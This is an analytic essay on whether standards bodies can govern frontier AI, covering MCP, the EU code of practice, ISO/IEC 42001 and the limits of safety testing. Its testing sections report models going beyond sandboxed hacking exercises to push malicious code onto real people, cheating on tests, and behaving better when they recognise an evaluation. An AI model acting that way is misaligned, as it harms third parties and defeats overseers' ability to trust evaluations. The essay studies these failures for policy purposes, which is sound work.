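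Only CEN, CENELEC and ETSI can produce harmonised standards. The W3C is not one of them, and WCAG acquired this role only because those three organisations put its criteria into EN 301 549. A new body for frontier AI would also need their cooperation for its standards to gain the same role.

Courts can also treat a standard as evidence of reasonable care, but an industry cannot fully protect itself by writing a lax one. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most of the industry did not supply radios either, but the court decided that a whole industry could be too slow to adopt an obvious precaution.

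Under the World Trade Organization's (WTO) agreement on technical barriers to trade, a country that regulates a product must base its rules on relevant international standards, unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim. Peru relied on this requirement to win a case against the EU in 2002. The EU had reserved the name "sardines" for one species of fish, but Peru exported another, which an international food standard allowed to be sold under names such as "Pacific sardines".

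In 2000 a WTO committee set out six principles for developing international standards:

- Transparency: the body publishes its plans and drafts and accepts comments.
- Openness: bodies from all WTO members can take part.
- Impartiality and consensus: the process does not favour any country or supplier.
- Effectiveness and relevance: the standard meets a real need and does not distort trade.
- Coherence: the body avoids duplicating or contradicting others' work.
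- Development: developing countries get help to participate.

The WTO's appeal judges relied on these principles in a 2012 case about "dolphin-safe" labels on tuna. They refused to recognise the rules of one fisheries agreement as an international standard because countries could join only by invitation. A consortium limited to a few American AI companies would probably fail for a similar reason. Even a standard that qualified might have little legal force under the WTO agreement, because the agreement covers goods and most people use frontier models as an online service.

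### Standards in frontier AI law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, already leaves room for an AI standard. It requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they approach "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The last category is broad enough to include the work of a new private body.

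SB 53 does not specify which standards a developer must follow, or how closely. In this respect it resembles California's Do Not Track rule, which a website could satisfy by disclosing that it ignored the signal. But SB 53 also requires developers to follow their own published frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If a developer's framework commits it to a particular standard, ignoring that standard can break the law. The drawback is that a cautious lawyer may advise the developer to promise as little as possible.

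Article 40 of the EU's AI Act extends the presumption of conformity to general-purpose AI models, including frontier models. Harmonised standards for these models do not exist yet, and Europe's AI standards are generally running late. In the meantime, Article 56 provides for codes of practice, and a developer can use an approved code to show that it meets its duties. For the most capable models, these duties include testing, reducing serious risks and reporting accidents. A developer that follows neither a code nor a harmonised standard has to show the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

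The Commission published a code for general-purpose models in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signing was voluntary, but Meta still has to comply with the Act, under which fines can reach 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Advertisers who walked out of the Do Not Track talks faced no comparable duty. Companies also cannot avoid their duties by stalling the standards work, because Article 41 lets the Commission write its own specifications if the standards bodies do not deliver standards.

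### Private bodies as lawmakers

Critics usually object that these arrangements hand lawmaking to people nobody elected. If a company can show that it obeys the law by following a standard, the people who write the standard largely decide what the law means in practice, and many of them work for the companies it covers. The public may also have to pay to read the standard, since many standards bodies sell their documents. In 2024 the EU's highest court ruled that the public was entitled to see several harmonised standards on toy safety because they formed part of EU law. The W3C avoids this access problem by publishing its standards for free.

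Defenders reply that governments keep control of the important steps. Legislators set the goal, and regulators choose the text and can reject a bad one. The US Justice Department took public comments before it adopted WCAG, and EU governments can formally object to a harmonised standard. Parliaments are unlikely to debate details such as the luminance of grey text, so without private standards those details would probably fall to officials, who would have to consult many of the same specialists.

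This works well for technical details, but many of those details also determine who is protected. A contrast ratio of 4.5 to 1 is meant to be enough for people with 20/40 vision, but it leaves out many with 20/80 vision, who need about 7 to 1. The W3C published both ratios, at different levels, and left the choice to governments, which chose AA, the level that requires 4.5 to 1. An AI standards body could do the same for protection against model theft, for instance. It could define several levels, explain what kind of attacker each would probably stop, and let elected governments decide which to require.

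## What standards bodies have produced for AI so far

Rival AI companies already share several technical standards. The most successful is an interoperability standard, like HTML, that lets AI systems use other companies' software, and most large AI companies adopted it within about a year. Risk management standards have been slower to arrive, and most of them require a company to have a procedure without specifying how safe its models must be.

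### The Model Context Protocol

An AI agent answers questions and also carries out tasks using other software, such as reading a calendar to arrange a meeting. Until late 2024, developers usually wrote a separate connector for each pair of AI application and outside service, so 5 applications and 200 services could require 1,000 connectors. If everyone supports one protocol, each application and each service needs to be adapted only once, for a total of 205 adaptations.

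Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP) on 25 November 2024 to solve a problem described in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024): every new data source needed "its own custom implementation".

Suppose someone asks an AI assistant to find their company's documents about otters. The company runs an MCP server, a program that offers its search function to AI applications. The assistant's application requests a list of tools from the server, each with a name, a description and the inputs it needs. The model picks the search tool from the list, and the application sends the server a short message. In the example in Model Context Protocol (2026), this message contains the request type ("tools/call"), the tool ("search"), the query ("otters"), the protocol version and the application's name. The server runs the search and returns the results, which the application passes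 to the model. If the server needs the user's confirmation first, it replies that input is required, and the application repeats the request with the answer attached.

MCP spread quickly. OpenAI, one of Anthropic's closest rivals, announced support in March 2025, and Google followed in April. By December 2025 there were more than 10,000 public MCP servers, and ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot all used the protocol. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports that monthly downloads of MCP's software kits rose from over 90 million in November 2025 to over 700 million a year later. These figures exaggerate the number of users because automated systems download the same kit repeatedly, but actual use has grown too. *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) reports that ChatGPT users' requests called MCP tools 98 times as often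 in August 2026 as in January.

This is how companies behave in the format game. Anthropic's rivals could use MCP for free, and a company that invented its own format would have had to persuade thousands of services to support a second one. No standards body was involved at first, and the MCP project adopted formal rules for making decisions only in July 2025. Soria Parra and Delimarsky recall that two Anthropic engineers developed the protocol in a few months in 2024. The W3C usually takes far longer to develop a standard.

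MCP also shows how little an interoperability standard can do to control conduct. The 2025 versions of the specification tell applications to get the user's consent before running a tool, but acknowledge that the protocol itself cannot enforce this, so an application that never asks can still connect.

### The Agentic AI Foundation

On 9 December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, which it founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block. The foundation is a fund within the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after shared software such as the Linux operating system. According to Agentic AI Foundation (2025), Block contributed goose, a program for running agents, and OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for giving coding agents instructions about a project. More than 60,000 open-source projects had already adopted AGENTS.md. Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web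 Services joined at the highest membership level.

Giving a protocol away reassures rivals that its inventor cannot later change it to hurt them. However, Anthropic kept some influence over the Model Context Protocol after donating it. In *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025), it promised that the project would keep making decisions the same way, and one of the protocol's two inventors is still a lead maintainer.

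According to Agentic AI Foundation (2026), the foundation had 305 members by 22 October 2026, close to the W3C's 335 at the start of that year. The foundation's members include the large Chinese technology company Ant Group and the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

In August 2026 the foundation also took in Agent2Agent, a protocol that Google had announced in April 2025. MCP connects an agent to tools, while Agent2Agent lets one company's agent hand work to another's. Each agent publishes a "card" that lists its skills and how to contact it. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) counts more than 150 organisations as backers. But backing a protocol takes little effort, and Rijo's *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (2026) reports that only 5 of 22 AI firms use it. An agent is useful with tools even if no other company has agents, so companies had a more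 immediate reason to adopt MCP.

### Refusing AI training

In early 2025 the IETF began working on a better version of robots.txt, the file that gives instructions to crawlers. The rules in the file normally apply to crawlers by name, so a site owner who objects to AI training has to add each new crawler to the file. Hazaël-Massieux had warned in *AI & the Web*, a 2024 paper by the W3C's staff, that owners were unlikely to keep up.

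The IETF group has adopted two drafts, one defining the uses that a website can refuse and the other explaining how to express the refusal. *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026) reports that after nearly two years of talks, the group is close to a definition of "AI training" and has provisionally agreed on most of a definition of "search". The group is still arguing about what happens after training, for example when a chatbot reads a page to answer a question.

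On 30 October 2026, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they would support a simpler signal. Kelley's *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal* proposed putting the name of a purpose where a robots.txt file normally names a crawler. A site owner could then use a few lines to refuse AI training by every participating company. Kelley, who works for Anthropic, submitted the proposal as an individual, and it has no official standing at the IETF. But the four companies have the same kind of power over this signal that browser makers had over HTML. Cooper thinks it may still become the standard in practice, because they have promised to support it by 2027.

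The signal does not let a site accept search while refusing everything else, although Google and Microsoft control almost the whole search market and could have offered this option. The companies will not all treat the signal the same way. At Google, it will also stop Gemini from drawing on a page to support its answers, according to Rijo's *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (2026).

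Website owners also cannot easily find out whether a company respected their preferences. Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, notes that the IETF group does not try to enforce preferences or determine whether anyone has respected them. A second IETF group is developing a way for crawlers to prove their identity, which should expose impostors but cannot show what a company does with a page after collecting it. The preference signal is therefore harder to police than Global Privacy Control.

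OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* calls the commitment voluntary, but the companies also had legal reasons to make it. Publishers have sued several of them over training data. Cooper adds that the EU's code of practice for AI models helped prompt the IETF's work, and that companies that sign the code promise to follow machine-readable preferences.

### Labels for AI-generated media

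The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in 2021, publishes a format for recording where a picture, video or sound file came from. A camera or an image generator attaches a record of how it made the file, together with a digital fingerprint of the contents, and signs both cryptographically. Anyone can check who signed the record and whether the contents have changed since. OpenAI, Google and Meta later joined the coalition's steering committee, and OpenAI began attaching these records to its images in February 2024.

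A label does not prove that a picture is truthful. Its absence proves nothing either, because a screenshot of a labelled picture is a copy without the label. Websites also often remove labels from uploaded files or do not display them. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded a labelled video made with OpenAI's Sora to eight large platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was artificial, in a notice that was easy to miss.

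Hazaël-Massieux expected that technical means alone could not enforce such labels, but thought the labels could spread if AI systems added them automatically, and that regulators could build on them. California has begun to do so with a law that will require large platforms to show users this kind of information from January 2027.

### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a management-system standard, which describes how an organisation should run itself. A company that follows it adopts an AI policy, makes named people responsible for AI, assesses its systems' risks and effects on people, documents its data and corrects problems it finds. The standard lists 38 controls, and the company must justify any it leaves out. The International Chamber of Commerce paper *AI governance and standards* (2025) calls ISO/IEC 42001 the cornerstone of the international standards for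 AI.

Companies can hire an outside auditor to certify them. The auditor first reads the company's policies, then interviews staff and examines a sample of records. If the company's own procedure requires an impact assessment before each release, the auditor might pick three releases and ask to see the assessments. A certificate usually lasts three years, with a smaller check each year. Amazon's cloud business obtained one in November 2024 and Anthropic in January 2025.

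The certificate is weak evidence of how a model behaves, because the standard sets no limits on behaviour and the auditor does not have to test the model. One company might refuse to release any model that gives useful help with a biological weapon in more than 1% of tests, while another accepts up to 20%. Both could be certified if they wrote down their limits, gave reasons for them and followed their own procedures. A company can also choose which of its products or departments the certificate covers.

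An audit of this kind still has some value, because it is hard for a company to learn from an accident, or for an inspector to investigate one, if the company kept no records. But a customer would be wrong to take the certificate as proof that a model is safe.

### Europe's late standards

In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write standards for the AI Act. Their joint committee, JTC 21, was to cover ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. The standards were for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as sorting job applications or deciding who gets a loan. The committee did not finish on time, but its work would not have produced a standard for frontier AI anyway, because the request did not cover the duties of companies that build general-purpose models.

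The requested standards were due by the end of April 2025, but the first, on quality management, went out for public comment only on 30 October that year.

The delay had several causes. The committee started work more than a year before the Act took effect, so the experts were writing details for a law that was still changing. They could not just adopt ISO/IEC 42001, because it largely lets an organisation decide which risks matter to it, whereas the Act protects other people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Agreeing on when a hiring program respects fundamental rights is much harder than agreeing on how thick a cable's insulation should be. Many of the experts were volunteers with other jobs, and they had to reach consensus across many countries. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC gave the most delayed drafts to a small group and allowed standards that had passed the previous vote to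 skip the final one.

Slow work on standards delayed parts of the EU's AI Act, whether or not anyone intended it to. Companies would have had to comply with the high-risk duties from August 2026 without standards to follow, so in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay. The EU then moved most of these duties to December 2027, and those for AI built into products such as machinery to August 2028. It could have kept the original date and had the Commission write its own specifications, as Article 41 of the Act allows.

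ICC objects instead that separate European standards may differ slightly from ISO's and force companies to meet both. This is a natural worry for an organisation that represents international business, but ISO's standard would not have given the protection the Act promises.

### The EU's code of practice

The EU used a faster method for general-purpose models. Work on the code of practice began on 30 September 2024, with nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities and civil society. Independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, led the working groups. They published three drafts, took comments on each and finished on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks late but less than ten months after work began.

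It was quick mainly because the experts wrote the text themselves and did not need consensus. Companies could object to a passage but could not block it. Some civil-society groups complained that AI developers had better access to the experts than they did. Unequal access is a danger when a few people write the text in a hurry.

The code's safety and security chapter covers the most capable models. It commits a developer to assess four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control over the model, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The developer must explain in advance which level of risk it would accept, protect its models against theft, report serious incidents, and normally let outside evaluators test the models. As under ISO/IEC 42001, the developer sets many of the limits itself, but it must send its reasoning to the Commission, which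 can demand changes and, since August 2026, impose fines under the Act.

Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and the French developer Mistral also signed in the summer of 2025. The first published list of signatories included no Chinese developers.

### The W3C's own work on AI

The W3C has concentrated on where AI meets the web. Its Web Machine Learning Working Group is standardising a way for web pages to run AI models on the user's device (de Vries, 2026, *AI, web, and standards*). Community groups are discussing agents and how they communicate, and another community group has drafted WebMCP, which lets a website offer tools directly to an agent in the browser.

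WebMCP is only a community group's draft, but companies are already using it. In *WebMCP connects the Web to AI Assistants and Agents*, Nabors (2026) found that Google was testing it in Chrome and OpenAI supported it in ChatGPT's built-in browser. The two companies and several partners were urging websites to adopt it while its basic commands were still changing.

Hazaël-Massieux pointed out that the W3C's usual tests work well when a browser should produce the same result every time, but are harder to apply when a browser feature relies on an AI model. Two browsers with different models may give different answers to the same request, and it is not obvious which one has failed.

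In October 2026 the W3C's staff proposed going further. Le Hegaret (2026), in *W3C and the State of the Web in the AI Era*, argues that the W3C should be the place where AI companies and the rest of the web discuss how agents should behave. According to KIberblick's *W3C will Regeln für KI-Agenten im Web* (2026), the plan includes a working group on agents. The group would deal with asking for the user's approval before sensitive actions, and with prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in a web page to take control of an agent that reads it. The paper reports that requests from AI agents grew by more than 1,700% in the year to September 2026, but only 2.3% of agents' visits in June reached a checkout or payment page. The W3C might therefore still have time to set rules before many people shop through agents.

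Two days after the staff finished that paper, the W3C's Technical Architecture Group published *User Agents* (Yasskin and Capadisli, 2026), which lists protection, honesty and loyalty as duties that software owes the person using it. An AI agent that took payment from a shop to recommend its products would presumably breach the duty of loyalty. The document clearly sets a norm of conduct, but neither the W3C nor its members have endorsed it, and companies face no penalty for ignoring it.

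The closest the W3C has come to working on AI safety is a community group proposed in May 2026. W3C's *Proposed Group* (2026) describes a plan for AI services to publish their safety limits in a form that other software can read and negotiate over. The group would not write policies on AI ethics or governance, standards for training or aligning models, or schemes for certification and auditing. Anyone can propose such a group, and this one needed only five supporters to start, so the proposal does not represent W3C policy. But the plan resembles the W3C's approach to content labels with PICS in the 1990s.

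### American agencies and the Frontier Model Forum

In the United States, NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It is voluntary guidance for organisations, similar in aim to ISO/IEC 42001 but without certification. The government created an AI Safety Institute within NIST later that year, and in August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to new models for testing. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and put more emphasis on national security and American competitiveness.

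CAISI is useful because its staff can test a model directly, which an ISO auditor does not do. But the 2024 agreements were voluntary and did not commit the companies to meet any particular standard. In February 2026 CAISI began an initiative on standards for AI agents, with interoperability as one of its main aims.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded their own body, the Frontier Model Forum, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. It publishes reports on subjects such as testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. In March 2025 it announced that all its members had agreed to share information about threats and about their models' weaknesses and dangerous abilities. The Forum does not certify or punish its members, so its reports are closer to shared advice than to standards.

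### Interoperability and conduct in this record

MCP fits the theory of interoperability standards almost perfectly. The EU's code fits the theory of conduct standards, since companies that refuse to sign it are still bound by the law. Several other cases fit these theories less well.

C2PA's labels use a shared format, but they have not spread as easily as MCP because the companies that would display them have little reason to. A social network that shows the label helps its viewers recognise a fake, but the network gains little and may lose some popular videos. Although the format is an interoperability standard, viewers only see the label if the network chooses to display it, which is a matter of conduct.

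ISO/IEC 42001, by contrast, is a conduct standard that companies adopt without a law requiring it. Customers like to see the certificate, and a company can earn it without giving up any model it wants to sell. The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement is also voluntary, and although companies give something up by taking part, each may learn something useful from the others.

The training signal is the most encouraging exception. Four rival companies agreed to let websites refuse them something valuable, which the advertisers in the Do Not Track talks never did. But the agreement is only a few weeks old and leaves out search. How well it works will become clear once the companies have implemented it and many websites use it.

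None of these documents both sets a fixed limit on what a frontier model may do and requires an outsider to check that the model stays within it. Weak incentives are one explanation. Another is that a standards body would first have to know how to measure the behaviour it wanted to limit.

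## Whether frontier AI safety can be specified and tested

Anyone can usually test whether a browser follows a web standard, but nobody has a comparable test for whether a frontier AI model is safe. This limits what an AI standard can require, whoever writes it.

### Checking an output and sampling behaviour

A web conformance test gives the browser an input and specifies the output it must produce. A test page might contain a box 200 pixels wide and, inside it, a box set to half that width. The browser fails if it does not make the inner box 100 pixels wide. The same browser version should give the same result on another day or another computer, so one run is normally enough.

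A safety evaluation observes only a sample of a model's behaviour. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request can produce different answers. When a model works as an agent, one early choice can change everything it does afterwards. There is rarely a single correct output, so a person or another model has to judge, for example, whether an answer would have helped a poisoner or only repeated a chemistry textbook.

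In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, set Anthropic's Mythos 5 a series of hacking challenges on a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. In the worst case it tried to slip malicious code into a stranger's software project. If every run carried the same risk, a tester would have had a 79% chance of seeing nothing wrong in one run and a 31% chance in five.

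Asking a model what it thinks is acceptable and marking the answer right or wrong would be much easier, but it could produce precise scores that don't measure how the model behaves. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test, done for AISI in a simulated copy of the incident. Mythos 5 often went ahead with the attack in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm a real person. Five of the six other models tested did this too.

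### What a clean result proves

Suppose a model fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that a clean result leaves open at 95% confidence, one sets this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

When p is small, this gives p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n, which is very nearly 3/n.

After 1,000 clean trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million uses. The true rate may be zero, but the test can't show that. To lower the limit to one in a million, testers would need about three million clean trials. A plan by Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, would give them at most 30 days before release, so they would have to run 100,000 trials a day. That is possible with short questions, but hardly with tasks that take an agent hours.

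The trials must also be independent, because a thousand rewordings of one question may give little more information than the question itself. Some users will try to make the model fail. At a failure rate of 0.3%, a user who makes about 231 independent attempts has an even chance of succeeding at least once.

A failure rate also depends on which uses one counts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes two searches for cases where its Claude models had broken into real systems. The first covered about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three incidents, or one in 47,000. After finding a fourth, the company searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as serious, for a rate of one in 120 million. Neither figure is a general failure rate for Claude. All four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside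 partner, where a faulty setup had connected the models to the internet. If a standard required fewer than one failure in a million without specifying the situations, a company could meet it by adding easy trials.

### Models that recognise tests

These calculations also assume that the tests resemble real use. That assumption failed for Volkswagen's diesel cars, which engineers had programmed to detect an official emissions test and run more cleanly during it. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. An AI model can learn to detect tests without anyone intending it, because invented scenarios tend to be odd in some way.

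Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of its attempts, while Opus 5.5, a newer Anthropic model, never did. However, the newer Anthropic models were also far more likely to suspect that someone was testing their conduct. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in its reasoning only 2% of the time. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell how much of the improvement was real. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks better training may have contributed. Both explanations could be partly right, and a pass mark would not distinguish between them.

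Other results from 2026 suggest that the problem is general. In separate work on whether models would sabotage safety research, UK AISI found that every model it tested could, when asked, reliably distinguish the test scenarios from records of real use. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the research firm Neo Research found that the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can tell when someone is evaluating them. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small, tentative experiment in which Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts at a task, but in only 7% when a line was added saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version.

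Safety tests can make a model look worse than it behaves in real use, so a standards body cannot rely on a safety margin to correct the results. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' behaviour in OpenAI's safety evaluations with their behaviour in similar real situations, and all six did worse in the evaluations. Telling an agent only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for did, and correct and false descriptions moved the results in opposite directions.

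Testers also cannot simply discard the runs in which a model mentions being tested. Anthropic acknowledges in its report on Mythos 5 that the model does not always say when it recognizes a test. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the same uncertainty about OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which mentioned tests far less often than its predecessor, perhaps because it noticed them less often or perhaps only because it said so less often.

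More realistic tests should help. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had models work as research assistants inside a simulated AI company and checked how well the models could distinguish this from real deployment. Testers can also compare test results with records of real use, as OpenAI has begun to do. European regulators similarly added on-road emissions tests after the Volkswagen scandal. But evidence from real use mostly arrives after release, and somebody outside the company needs access to it.

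### Tests that expire

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that measures AI progress, launched the ARC-AGI-3 test in March 2026. It consists of small interactive games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People could solve all of them, while frontier models scored under 1%. By September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7% for that model. In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% on the foundation's standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, which Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, calls special. Eight months after its launch, the test had little room left to measure further progress.

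The setup, or harness, is the software around a model, which determines such things as what notes the model can keep between moves. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, reports that the harness made an even bigger difference in September, when GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with OpenAI's harness instead of the foundation's. If a standard had required extra safeguards for any model scoring above 80%, Astra would have needed them when tested with OpenAI's harness but not with the foundation's.

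Scoring rules can matter even more. The independent evaluator METR estimates the length of the longest tasks a model can complete reliably, measured by how long they would take a human expert. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that the estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270, depending on how METR scored the cheating.

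Formal standards cannot keep up with this. An ISO standard takes 18 to 36 months, and a W3C standard usually takes longer. If an ISO committee had started work the day ARC-AGI-3 came out, it would have finished in September 2027 at the earliest, ten months after a model scored 100%. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) adds that committees typically wait five years to revise an ISO standard, though they can begin sooner.

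ARC-AGI-3 measures general ability, but its short life is relevant to safety. Companies often argue that a model is safe because it lacks some skill, such as the ability to guide an amateur through making a virus. They can no longer make that argument once a model passes the test for that skill.

One remedy is to revise the tests every quarter. Three months is too short for a normal consensus procedure, so a standards body would have to keep the general requirements stable and let a small panel of experts replace the tests. The panel would also need to run some older models on each new test to make scores from different quarters comparable. This seems workable, but it gives the panel a lot of power.

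Secret test sets stop companies from training their models on the answers, and ARC Prize keeps some of its games back for this reason. But outsiders cannot find mistakes in questions they have never seen, and if the model runs on the company's own computers, the company could see the questions. The panel could publish each set after retiring it, unless the questions would help someone build a weapon. A model could still recognise that it is being tested, even if the questions are secret.

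A third remedy is a "living standard" like WHATWG's. This works for HTML because browser makers all want existing pages to keep working. But a company that expects to fail a safety test has a reason to argue for changing the test before its next release, and continual revision would give it many chances to do so. Dated editions would help, along with a rule that systems are judged by the edition in force when their testing starts.

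Certificates can also become outdated, because a company may update a model many times after an audit. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026) warns that one-time certification fails if the system changes between measurements. A certificate would have to name the exact version, and the standard would have to define which changes require a new test. A developer that had to repeat every test after every small update might put off fixing minor faults.

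### Roberts and Ziosi on what to standardise, when and by whom

The fullest study of this question is Roberts and Ziosi's *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (2025). They interviewed 50 people who write, use or compete with AI standards, with the fairness of large language models as their case study.

Their interviewees respected the established bodies but described several obstacles. Companies have little reason to adopt most AI standards, and the number of documents to choose from overwhelms them. Participation is also uneven. One interviewee said that large technology companies pay people to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil-society experts struggle to find five. Some of those companies place employees on several countries' committees, which gives them influence in more than one national vote. Yet OpenAI and some other frontier developers were largely absent. Efforts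 to include more people had slowed the work because newcomers reopened nearly settled questions.

Fairness also raises disagreements that engineers cannot settle by measurement. An American rule of thumb treats hiring as suspect if one group's success rate is below four-fifths of the most successful group's. For example, an employer that interviews half of the men who apply should interview at least 40% of the women. One interviewee said that using a system built to this rule would be illegal in the UK.

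Roberts and Ziosi conclude that ISO and similar bodies should concentrate on "trailing-edge" problems, where good practice is well established, and leave "leading-edge" ones alone. They distinguish standards, which give general rules and procedures, from specifications, which set detailed technical requirements. A standard for a shipping container can include everything a manufacturer needs, but a standard for a frontier model can't, because details such as how to run a particular test change too quickly. They recommend that AI security institutes and industry consortia write the specifications in partnership with the formal bodies, and note that the links between those bodies and the institutes looked weak.

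This is a sensible division of labour, but it moves much of the power to whoever writes the specifications. If an ISO standard requires "adequate" testing for biological risk and a consortium of AI companies defines an adequate test, the consortium has made the important decision. Fairness may also be an unusually hard case. People disagree about what a fair hiring decision is, but almost nobody thinks a chatbot should help make nerve gas. The dispute there is over how much risk to accept, and Roberts and Ziosi's scheme does not settle who should decide that.

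### What is ready now

Terms and reporting formats are the easiest place to start. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats the model as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry. Anthropic puts Mythos 5 in CB-1, which concerns known chemical and biological weapons, but not in CB-2, which concerns new ones. A reader cannot tell from these labels which model is more dangerous. Published counts for the July incident also differ. XenoSpectrum cites AISI's count of 19 improper actions in 10 of 122 runs, which covers seven models, while Anthropic's count of 9 in 43 covers only its own. Both are correct, but a hurried official could easily think they conflict.

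A common report could list the exact model version, the harness, which safeguards were on, the number of trials and failures, and how the tester scored cheating. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes* notes that in 2024 NIST already listed terminology and incident response plans as ready for standardisation. Standardising the report too early would do fairly little harm. A form with fixed categories might hide a new kind of failure, but the body could leave space for a free description and add the category later.

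Developers' processes are nearly as ready to be standardized. ISO/IEC 42001 covers general management, and a frontier standard could be more specific about who may stop a release, how long a company keeps its records and how soon it reports an accident. It could also require testers to check, before they start, what a model can access, which might have prevented the break-ins during Anthropic's evaluations. These rules would still apply when a better model came out. Setting them too early would mostly waste money, for example by requiring a small laboratory to produce a large company's paperwork, which it cannot afford.

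Evaluation methods are only partly ready. NIST put shared testing practices on its list too, but two years later the Council on Foreign Relations article, co-written by a former NIST adviser, found no settled science of frontier assessment. Both views can be right, because knowing how to run and report a test is different from knowing what passing it proves. A standard could already require a minimum number of trials, an estimate of uncertainty and a check for test awareness, but nobody knows enough to choose a set of questions and declare any model that passes safe. If a standards body did so anyway, companies would train for those questions, and testers would have less time to look for failures that nobody had thought of. AISI, for example, discovered Mythos 5's misconduct while measuring its hacking skill.

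Thresholds for release are the least ready, although they are what most people have in mind when they ask for a safety standard. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. An outside body would find such a judgment harder, because Anthropic had full access to the model and had written the threshold itself. The outside body would also have to decide what failure rate to tolerate, which depends on how many people will try to misuse the model and how much harm one success would do.

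A threshold that is too lax could do more harm than having no threshold, since a company could cite it in its defense after an accident and regulators might become less vigilant. One that is too strict would keep useful models from the public and give companies a reason to leave the body. A more modest standard would require further precautions, such as stronger safeguards or an outside review, when a model scores high, but would not treat a low score as permission to release. Mistakes would then do less harm, though a company that kept scoring just below the threshold would still avoid the precautions.

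### The precedent of aviation

Supporters of early standards can reply that other fields set standards before their science was complete. Regulators approve medicines that nobody fully understands, and banks protect payments with standard ciphers that no one has proved unbreakable. Aviation had safety rules long before engineers understood everything that could bring down an aircraft.

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, is a good test of this argument. It entered service in May 1952 with a pressurised cabin that was stronger than British rules required. Those rules dealt mainly with how much pressure a cabin could withstand, and much less with the fatigue caused by pressurising it thousands of times. De Havilland did test a section of the fuselage for fatigue, and it survived more than 15,000 simulated flights. But in January and April 1954, two Comets broke up in the air after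 about 1,290 and 900 pressurised flights, killing 56 people.

Investigators put a whole Comet in a water tank and raised and lowered the pressure until the cabin split, after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights. They also found that De Havilland's earlier test had been reassuring because the company had already used the same section for a strength test, and the heavy overload had happened to make the metal around the windows more resistant to fatigue. The Comets that carried passengers had never undergone an overload of that size. In a sense, the company had tested a different aircraft from the one it sold. Tests of an AI model could mislead in the same way if the model behaves better when it recognises a test.

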